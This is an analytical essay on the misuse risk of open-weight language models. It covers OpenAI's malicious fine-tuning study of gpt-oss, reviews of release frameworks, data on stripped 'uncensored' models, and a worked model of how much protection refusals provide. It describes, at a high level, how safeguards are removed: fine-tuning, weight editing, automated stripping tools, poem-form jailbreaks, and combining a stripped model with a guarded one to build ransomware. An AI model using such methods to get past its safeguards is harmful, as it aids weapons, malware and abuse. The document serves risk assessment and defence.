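The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI reports that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $10.5 million at the $5 an hour assumed earlier, so this attacker could spend a substantial fraction of the original computing cost. By comparison, Volkov removed a 70B model's refusals for under $2.50.

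Much of that budget would go on making the model more capable. The researchers removed the refusals from a nearly finished version of the 120B model. They also trained one copy to be better at biology and another at cybersecurity, using the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They didn't do this for AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training wouldn't change this.

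### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser, which had improved earlier models' scores on similar tests. They also trained it on expert material and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it was furthest behind human experts. The table compares the resulting model's scores with the expert scores OpenAI used as reference points.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
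|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge and planning across five stages of a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Things scientists usually learn from colleagues or hands-on work | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding and fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (stronger baseline) | Below both |
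| TroubleshootingBench | The same skill, with procedures that aren't online | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model did well on knowledge questions but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness matters for OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" trying to create known biological threats. A beginner who can't tell what went wrong may not get far, even with correct background knowledge. But most of the tests use harmless questions as proxies, and none measures whether a beginner with the model succeeds in a laboratory.

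The researchers also compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone might get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other tests. In OpenAI's model card, which covers the final release version, o3 also leads on tacit knowledge, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points. The two models were probably about equal on that test.

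SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, when both could browse the web. OpenAI also compared it with two newer open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was clearly ahead both before and after fine-tuning.

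These comparisons probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get. The researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training or, in most of the tests, a browser. With both, those models might have matched or beaten gpt-oss.

### What the data filter contributed

OpenAI had tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology before any of this training. It had filtered out hazardous documents and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. To see whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that had learned from the full amount. They gave o4-mini the same training to remove refusals. The two models scored about the same on biology, which suggests that the halving had not worked.

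This is weak evidence against data filtering in general. A model that sees half of the material on a subject can still learn most of it, whereas for most of training O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their word list flagged. The two OpenAI models could also differ in other ways that hid an effect of filtering.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get little quick benefit from more pretraining of gpt-oss on biology data. But they say that pretraining it on the documents the filter removed might improve it further. They didn't test this, so their worst case covers an attacker who fine-tunes the model on biology data and gives it a browser, but not one who also pretrains it on the removed documents.

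### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for testing and blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested the model in five simulated networks, where it had to carry out several attack steps in sequence.

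The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so removing its refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either. The model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time.

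Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Other ways of improving the model added no more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws on a private machine, but would risk discovery much sooner when attacking a live system.

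These results cover models available in mid-2025. They don't show how much malicious training would add to a later open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which may have fewer of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss.

### From test scores to a release decision

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, the fine-tuned model was at most about as capable as o3, which was below High, so OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. Second, existing open-weight models were nearly as capable in biology, so releasing another would add little. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision but did not settle it alone.

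The comparison with o3 left little margin for error in biology, because o3 was itself close to the High threshold, according to METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and was one of the outside reviewers. In an early set of four biology evaluations, o3 had beaten the expert reference scores on all but ProtocolQA. Much therefore depended on that test, and METR asked OpenAI to check it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 scored below the experts.

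METR also asked what scores would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasons for them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check whether the result was safe enough to release, though they can check whether OpenAI trained the model thoroughly.

The outside review was also narrow. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered six urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned the thresholds.

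OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, of which it acted on 11. It rejected a recommendation, directly relevant to misuse, to estimate how much the open model would help someone who used closed models and switched to another model only when they refused. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused its harmless proxy questions, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That objection is reasonable, but it leaves the reviewer's question open, and a real attacker could well combine models in this way.

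Using the same threshold for closed and open-weight models is also a problem. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them. By that standard, a capability just below High might be acceptable in o3, which OpenAI can monitor and withdraw, but not in a model that anyone can download. OpenAI did give extra weight to what gpt-oss would add to existing models because it couldn't intervene after release, but that is a different precaution from lowering the threshold.

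### Why the real worst case could be higher

A developer can only measure the results of attacks it tries:

worst case measured = highest capability among the attacks tried ≤ highest capability among all possible attacks

Simulated tampering gives a better lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests do. Tse and colleagues call it a tighter upper bound, but someone else might always find a stronger attack. A developer that wants to release its model has some incentive to stop looking for stronger attacks once the results are acceptable.

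How close the measured figure is to the true one depends on how hard the developer tried. OpenAI tried much harder than most attackers could, and in cybersecurity none of several methods added much. The biology result is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and that their tools were basic. In other studies, more elaborate software around a model has improved performance. Casper and colleagues also warn that small amounts of fine-tuning and repeated rounds of reasoning can make a model much more capable than advertised.

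OpenAI also left out some people with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model and avoid most of the expense. OpenAI treated this as outside the scope of its study, but a released model could realistically become more dangerous this way without anyone intending it.

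Attackers' tools will also improve after release. In the gpt-oss study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The same weights would have scored lower without a browser, and better tools could raise the score again.

A developer can allow for this by requiring the measured capability to fall well short of the threshold:

measured capability + allowance for missed attacks and later tools < threshold

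Nobody has established how large the allowance should be. Researchers could estimate it by repeating the 2025 experiments on gpt-oss with newer training methods and tools. If the biology scores rose by 10 points, for example, an allowance of 2 points would have been too small. The result would come too late to affect the release of gpt-oss, but it could inform decisions about later models.

### When each release raises the baseline

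Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models is sensible up to a point. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one prevents little harm. But the same reasoning can justify a long series of releases that together greatly increase the risk.

Suppose that a capability score of 100 would be unacceptable and the best open-weight model scores 70. Each developer agrees to release a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best one already available. After six releases, the best open-weight model could score 100 even though every developer followed the rule. Because the rule doesn't limit the number of releases, it doesn't limit the total increase.

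The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing it. At first, the researchers compared it mainly with DeepSeek-R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found in further tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Their release made the additional risk from gpt-oss appear smaller, although gpt-oss was no safer than before. Once gpt-oss was released, the next developer had another strong model to use as a comparison.

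Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that a series of small advances doesn't carry open-weight models past a dangerous level. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release.

However, Tse and colleagues' own framework depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed ones. It would require the most intensive testing for models that exceed them, standard testing for models that match them, and only lighter measures for models well below them. As closed models improve, a model with a given capability moves into a less demanding category. A model well below the best closed ones in 2026 could be more capable than the best closed model of a year or two earlier. The framework's fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes could prevent this,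 but only if the lighter testing can detect when a model crosses one.

### Who else runs such tests

Few developers have reported testing deliberately stripped versions of their models before release. Casper and colleagues surveyed documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models from 2025, one from each of ten organisations:

| Safety measure | Models whose documents mention it |
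|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
| Testing under tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and their origins | 0 of 10 |

The other nine included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Z.AI. The image and video models in the survey, which people often use to make deepfakes, also came without reports of tampering tests. Casper and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

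The survey recorded only what developers had published, so it may have missed private tests. Its data also ends in October 2025, so the conclusion may no longer hold. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, describes how the company assessed two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, for open release. It says that neither is among the most capable models at the frontier. The assessment would be a second example of this kind of testing if the company trained the models as an attacker would, but a safety assessment before release doesn't necessarily involve that.

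Z.AI has become more cautious since the survey, in which the documents for its GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures. According to Tse and colleagues, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then access widened, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues don't say whether these included fine-tuning the model for harm. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the refusals harder to remove once the weights are public, as Fasano and colleagues showed by editing GLM-5.3's weights.

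Cost may explain part of the shortage. A test on the scale OpenAI imagined could cost millions of dollars, and even a large company can't try every combination of attack and settings. But Dombrowski and colleagues showed that removing a model's refusals and measuring what it can do is much cheaper. Any developer able to train a frontier model can afford this simpler test, though it wouldn't show what an attacker could add through further training.

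Developers also have little commercial reason to publish an alarming result, especially if their competitors don't run the test. Casper and colleagues add that, without common standards, developers may build superficial safeguards that work only against the attacks they chose to test.

### What the frameworks ask for

Tse and colleagues' framework clearly assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. It calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and says that auditors need full access to the weights. It also asks developers to estimate, before they start training, how much more dangerous the model will be without safeguards. The results then help to place a model in one of three zones:

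- **Green:** The developer may release the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions that others have stripped or trained to do harm.
- **Yellow:** The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, because the risk is tolerable only with further measures.
- **Red:** The developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a red line.

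A developer's green-zone assessment should still hold if the model stops refusing harmful requests the day after release. Developers may find that standard hard to apply. The framework requires an overall judgement about who could use the model, in what setting, with what capability, and how well society could cope. It gives no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could run the same tests on the same model and put it in different zones.

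OpenAI asks for something similar but less definite. It writes in its model card that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. It doesn't specify a budget, a minimum set of attacks or a score that would rule out release. OpenAI went well beyond removing refusals in the gpt-oss study, but another developer could call a much weaker test reasonable.

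Frameworks written for hosted models can give the wrong answer when developers apply them to open weights. Tse and colleagues wrote theirs to accompany Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which relies on identity checks, filters on the hosted service and oversight of customer use for models of intermediate risk. A developer that counted those measures when deciding whether to publish the weights would underestimate the risk, because those protections end with the release.

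Casper and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 work on managing the risks of open-weight models covers tampering tests, among other measures. Tse and colleagues report that European rules require providers of open models with systemic risk to do evaluations and adversarial testing. Adversarial testing can mean attacking a model only with prompts, so a developer could do it extensively without ever changing the weights.

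## How much protection an estimate should assign

Like Tse and colleagues' framework, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open weights to consider the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. But an estimate of total misuse also covers people who give up after a refusal, so the safeguards could still provide some protection.

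### The case for a figure above zero

Most people who use an open-weight model never look for a copy with its safeguards removed, judging by Sokhansanj's download counts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Some people with harmful intentions presumably don't know that such copies exist, so they are limited to what the original model will produce.

However, people with harmful intentions aren't typical users. Someone who wants working malware has a reason to look for an uncensored model and can find one quickly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* drew on a directory website that listed 352 models as uncensored.

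People can also end up using a stripped model without looking for one. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to one. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them. About 110 applications, including some of the chatbots, mentioned a link to a messaging service, where someone with no technical knowledge can talk to a stripped model through a bot. A language model classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, but 10a Labs didn't measure its accuracy. The company also didn't count how many people use the applications.

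A refusal might also stop people who act on impulse. Finding, downloading and running another model takes time, and they may lose interest. The data from 10a Labs suggests that small obstacles affect how many people strip safeguards from models. From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 newly stripped models a month on Hugging Face. Then a free tool automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts that had published a stripped model grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. The method wasn't new, so the effort had probably put off many of the newcomers.

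Convenience seems to have mattered to application developers as well. They created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This increase began before the new tool came out, around the time a simpler way of installing models became established. Open-weight models also improved over the same period, so ease of use may explain only part of either increase.

These figures are evidence that effort deters people, but also that much of that effort is no longer needed. They mostly describe hobbyists and developers. Neither 10a Labs nor Sokhansanj measured how many people with a harmful purpose gave up after a refusal, so anyone who bases an estimate on their data has to guess that number.

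The protection also depends on what the impulsive person wanted to do. Someone can send a threat or a scam message within minutes, and an interruption may prevent it, but making a biological weapon takes sustained work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing possible attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they are prepared to spend. A person who gives up after one refusal is prepared to spend very little time, and would probably not have finished a long project even with a model that never refused, so the safeguards prevent little expected harm in that case.

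The cost of hardware for the largest models is only a limited reason to credit their safeguards with protection, because a model needs the same machines with or without safeguards. The cost matters only if it keeps people on a hosted copy that still refuses. Someone with a laptop, for example, can use Kimi K3 only through a hosting company. If the company offers the original, this person gets refusals, whereas the company might have offered a version that complied if Moonshot had released K3 without safety training. The safeguards therefore provide some protection, but only until a company offers a copy with them removed, as one has with GLM-5.3.

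The person with the laptop could also settle for a smaller model with its safeguards removed. That model gives less help than K3 would, so the safeguards on K3 still prevent some harm.

Hosting companies often filter requests too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies that specialise in hosting know which models they are running, so developers could work with them to monitor misuse. But a company could put the same filter on a model with no safety training, so an estimate should count the filter as reducing harm from hosted copies without crediting the safeguards in the weights. People who run a model at home or on rented general-purpose machines avoid these filters.

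Finally, a stripped copy may be less capable than the original or may still refuse some requests. Either problem can stop someone who takes the first copy they find, but a more careful user will try others. Refusals that are hard to remove may also put people off a model. In Sokhansanj's data, the share of stripped models based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that people had found Phi's refusals hard to remove, but Phi may simply have become less popular. Even if he is right, these people probably switched to another family, since the share based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% to 32.1% over the same period.

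### A worked estimate

A simple formula can combine most of these arguments. For a group of people with a harmful purpose, let s be the share who use a stripped copy, k the share of the original capability that the copy keeps, and j the share of the help they want that the original model gives anyway. Then

protection = 1 − [s × k + (1 − s) × j]

The term in brackets is the average help the group gets, where 1 is the help it would get from a model with no safeguards. The formula matches the earlier definition of residual protection if harm is proportional to help.

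The numbers below are invented. They describe casual users, who mostly don't look for a copy with the safeguards removed, and determined users, who nearly always find one.

| | Casual users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use a stripped copy (s) | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Capability the copy keeps (k) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Help the original gives anyway (j) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Protection | 0.65 | 0.07 |

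For casual users, the calculation is 1 − [0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2] = 0.65. For determined users, it is 1 − [0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.2] = 0.065. The value j = 0.2 is close to the original models' 19.2% compliance rate on unsafe prompts in Sokhansanj's test, although that rate is only a rough guide to how much help people get.

An overall figure has to weight each group by the harm it would do if the model had no safeguards. Overall protection is about 0.36 if the two groups would do equal harm, but about 0.09 if determined users would do 95% of the harm.

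Weighting by the number of people instead of by expected harm can be very misleading. Suppose 99 out of every 100 people with a harmful purpose are casual users, and the average protection across people is 0.64. If each determined user would do about 1,900 times as much expected harm as a casual one, determined users account for 95% of the harm and the right figure is 0.09. A ratio that large would be absurd for scam messages, but not for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

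The next table starts from the case in which determined users do 95% of the harm and changes one input at a time. The ranges are also invented.

| Input | Range | Overall protection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm done by determined users | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.36 to 0.07 |
| Capability a stripped copy keeps (k) | 0.8 to 1 | 0.24 to 0.05 |
| Share of determined users with a stripped copy | 0.9 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.08 |
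| Help the original gives anyway (j) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.11 to 0.08 |
| Share of casual users with a stripped copy | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.10 to 0.08 |

The estimate depends most on how harm is divided between casual and determined users. If determined users cause nearly all of it, even a large change in casual users' behaviour hardly affects the total. Two people who assign the safeguards values of 0.4 and 0.05 may therefore agree about how easy refusals are to remove and disagree only about how much of the harm each group causes.

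The second factor is k, the share of capability that a stripped copy keeps. With k = 1, protection against determined users falls from 0.065 to 0.016, so about three-quarters of the original figure came from assuming that removing the safeguards reduces the model's capability by 5%. The earlier tests of stripped models showed that a careful attacker can often remove them with a smaller loss.

A lower k may be justified for long tasks, however. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and stripping a model makes it 5% less likely to succeed at each. The stripped model is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, as likely as the original to finish. With k = 0.6, protection against determined users is 0.41. But if a better removal method reduces the loss to 1% per step, k is about 0.90 and protection drops to 0.11. An attacker who can check each step and repeat the ones that fail would lose even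 less. Measurements of k on short exam questions can't show how much this compounding matters.

For casual users, j matters more than the table suggests. Tse and colleagues expect ordinary users to rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. A prompt that anyone can copy would raise j without any change to the weights, and the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro described earlier succeeded almost every time. Raising j from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces protection against casual users from 0.65 to 0.09, even though four-fifths of them still use the original model.

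### How long the protection lasts

The calculation so far assumes that stripped copies are available from the start. A safeguard could also be worth something if it delayed them. The average over a period is

average protection = (t ÷ T) × protection before + (1 − t ÷ T) × protection after

where T is how long people use the model and t is how long it takes for someone to publish a good stripped copy. Until then, everyone has to use the original, so protection is 1 − j, or 0.8 with the invented numbers.

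One tool's developer claimed that stripping a new model's safeguards took 90 minutes. That is about 0.01% of two years of use, too little to visibly change the average. A delay of one month would raise protection against determined users from 0.07 to 0.10, and a delay of six months would raise it to 0.25. A defence therefore has to last for months before it affects the estimate much.

These averages also assume that people would do harm at a constant rate. A patient attacker can wait for the stripped copy, so a delay may only postpone harm. But the first few months could be the most dangerous if a model is good at finding software flaws that defenders haven't yet fixed. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that, for releases in general, giving defenders the weights lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

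### What a release adds to existing means

Releasing a model may add little harm even if its safeguards provide no protection. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Suppose existing tools would lead to 95 units of harm, and releasing a model with useless safeguards would bring the total to 100, so the release adds 5 units. If existing tools would lead to only 20 units and the total were still 100, the release would add 80, even though the safeguards are equally useless in both cases.

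Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. An analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe how much of this risk exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

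They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, though that didn't mean they were wrong.

They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent to be considerable. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but an open image model adapted to depict a particular person made the job much easier for non-experts and could run on a phone.

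The first judgement dates from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. By May 2026, NPR was reporting on WXXI News that the most capable closed models were starting to get good at writing code to exploit flaws as well as finding them. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models about a year behind closed ones in general ability. As Kapoor and colleagues expected, marginal risk has to be reassessed as models improve.

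It can also be hard to agree on what to compare a release with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* warns that the results can be misleading without a shared baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the objection that each release makes the next one look safer, and points out that providers can withdraw closed models. A release could therefore look harmless beside a closed model, but turn out to have added more risk than the comparison suggested if the provider later withdraws that model.

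*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that OpenAI took a version of the marginal view with gpt-oss. But an estimate of marginal risk can't replace an estimate of residual protection. Finding that a release adds little risk gives a developer a reason to publish the weights, but no reason to believe that the model will keep refusing.

Existing models limit how much good safeguards can do, though. Suppose a developer releases a model whose refusals nobody can remove. Determined users can still turn to the best stripped model already available. If it has 80% of the new model's capability, k is 0.8, and protection against determined users is 1 − [0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2], or 0.21, so even a perfect defence would prevent only about a fifth of the harm. It would prevent much more if the new model were far ahead of every other open-weight model, so developers of the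 strongest models have the most to gain from tamper resistance.

### Closed models fail too

An estimate that gives an open-weight model's safeguards no credit shouldn't automatically give a closed model's safeguards full credit. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer, and want analysts to examine how well closed models' safeguards work. Several of the experiments described earlier removed refusals from closed models through paid fine-tuning services. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another removal, but notes that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public and that nobody can then reverse it. NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails, and that users can get past some refusals by writing the request as a poem.

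The same formula applies to a closed model if s is the share of people who get around its safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of determined users manage this but get only 80% of the help they want, because jailbreaks can make answers worse and the provider closes some accounts. With j still at 0.2, protection is 1 − [0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2], or 0.5.

If determined users would do 100 units of harm with no safeguards, they would do 50 with the closed model and 93.5 with the open one. Keeping the weights private therefore prevents 43.5 units. Someone who assumed the closed model was perfectly safe would put the benefit at 93.5, more than twice as much.

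People can combine the two kinds of model, which this comparison treats as separate choices. Sokhansanj describes a team that showed how to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, by getting basic malware from a stripped model and then improving it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The first model didn't need to be very good, and the requests to the second probably looked less harmful than a request to write ransomware from scratch. How much protection a closed model gives can therefore depend partly on which stripped models are available.

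Providers of closed models can keep improving their safeguards, so over time these models should be better protected than models with released weights. A fair estimate would compare the two over the same period, not just on the day of release.

### Different figures for different uses

A single figure for residual protection hides too much to be useful, because the answer depends on which harm the estimate is for.

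For rare catastrophes caused by capable people, such as an attack with a biological weapon, an estimate should give refusals no credit. These people are the determined users in the example, and the invented figure for them was under 0.02 when removing refusals did not reduce the model's capability. Rounding 0.02 down to zero changes an estimate of 100 units of harm by 2, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about how many such people exist. Rounding down is also the safer mistake, because a developer who relies on a small amount of protection that turns out not to exist can't recall the weights. An estimate can give some separate credit for knowledge that the model never learned.

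Common, low-skill harm, such as scams and harassment, is much harder to estimate. The invented figure for casual users was 0.65. It would be 0.07 if 60% of them used a stripped copy and a good jailbreak gave the rest 90% of the help they wanted. Neither figure is unreasonable given what researchers have measured so far. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service, and that developers should report this. Estimates for low-skill harm should therefore give a wide range.

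Image models are a reason to take the low end of that range seriously. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues say that people who make sexual images of others without consent are typically individuals acting alone or in online groups. They don't necessarily have much technical skill, but many have found and used altered models. The comparison isn't exact, because people often alter image models to add an ability, not just to remove a refusal. But it does show that low skill doesn't always mean a low value of s.

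Defences outside the model may prevent more of this kind of harm than refusals do. An email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a social media company can take down an abusive image without knowing which model produced it. If an estimate already accounts for the harm these defences prevent, it shouldn't also credit refusals with preventing that harm.

Safety training keeps most of its value against accidental harm to ordinary users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that the risk from open-weight models isn't limited to intentional misuse. A distressed person who asks a chatbot about self-harm isn't trying to defeat its safeguards and has usually never heard of abliteration. If 5% of such people use a stripped copy and the other inputs stay the same, protection is 0.76. This figure is separate from residual protection, which covers only misuse.

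Businesses that adapt a model can accidentally reduce this protection. If adaptation raised j from 0.2 to 0.4, protection for these users would fall from 0.76 to 0.57. Tse and colleagues add that many applications may be built on a few open-weight models and share their flaws. The original developer can publish a corrected version, but it protects people only if the businesses that built those applications adopt it.

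A developer who assumes that refusals give no protection when estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse should still train the model to refuse. Leaving out safety training would make little difference to a determined attacker and could harm many people who had no intention of misusing the model.

### What would justify a higher figure

The estimated protection against determined users should rise only after a safeguard has survived the attacks by skilled outsiders described earlier, and then only gradually. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, telling Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tests of a safeguard have the same limit, because an attack that hasn't been tried could still succeed.

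Researchers could also record how long after each new model's release someone publishes a working copy with the safeguards removed. They would have to include models of all sizes and test the copies, since a label is weak evidence that the safeguards are gone. If removal regularly took six months for the largest models, the case for a figure nearer 0.25 would be much stronger.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for assigning more protection. *Beyond the Binary* says that people shouldn't mistake it for evidence of safety. Three years would pass without a catastrophe 94% of the time if the annual chance of one were 2%, and 99.4% of the time if it were 0.2%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore does little to distinguish between these risks, even though one is ten times the other.

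Bengio and colleagues say a key gap in the evidence is how well technical measures against misuse of open-weight models work in practice. Part of that gap is not knowing which models people use to do harm. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use a model's weights to identify the earlier model it came from. Investigators could use these methods on models found on criminals' machines, and hosting companies could report how much of their traffic goes to copies with their safeguards removed. Both sources would miss people who are never caught, but they would be better evidence of harmful use than download counts.

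An experiment could measure the effect of friction more directly. Researchers could train a model to refuse a harmless task, such as writing about a particular fictional city, and pay volunteers to get the task done. Some volunteers would have ten minutes and others a week, and the researchers would count how many gave up, found a jailbreak or obtained a copy that complied. Volunteers paid a small amount may be less persistent than people with a grudge, so the researchers should also vary the payment. If the share who obtained a copy that complied were 60% rather than the 20% assumed above, protection against casual users would fall from 0.65 to 0.35.
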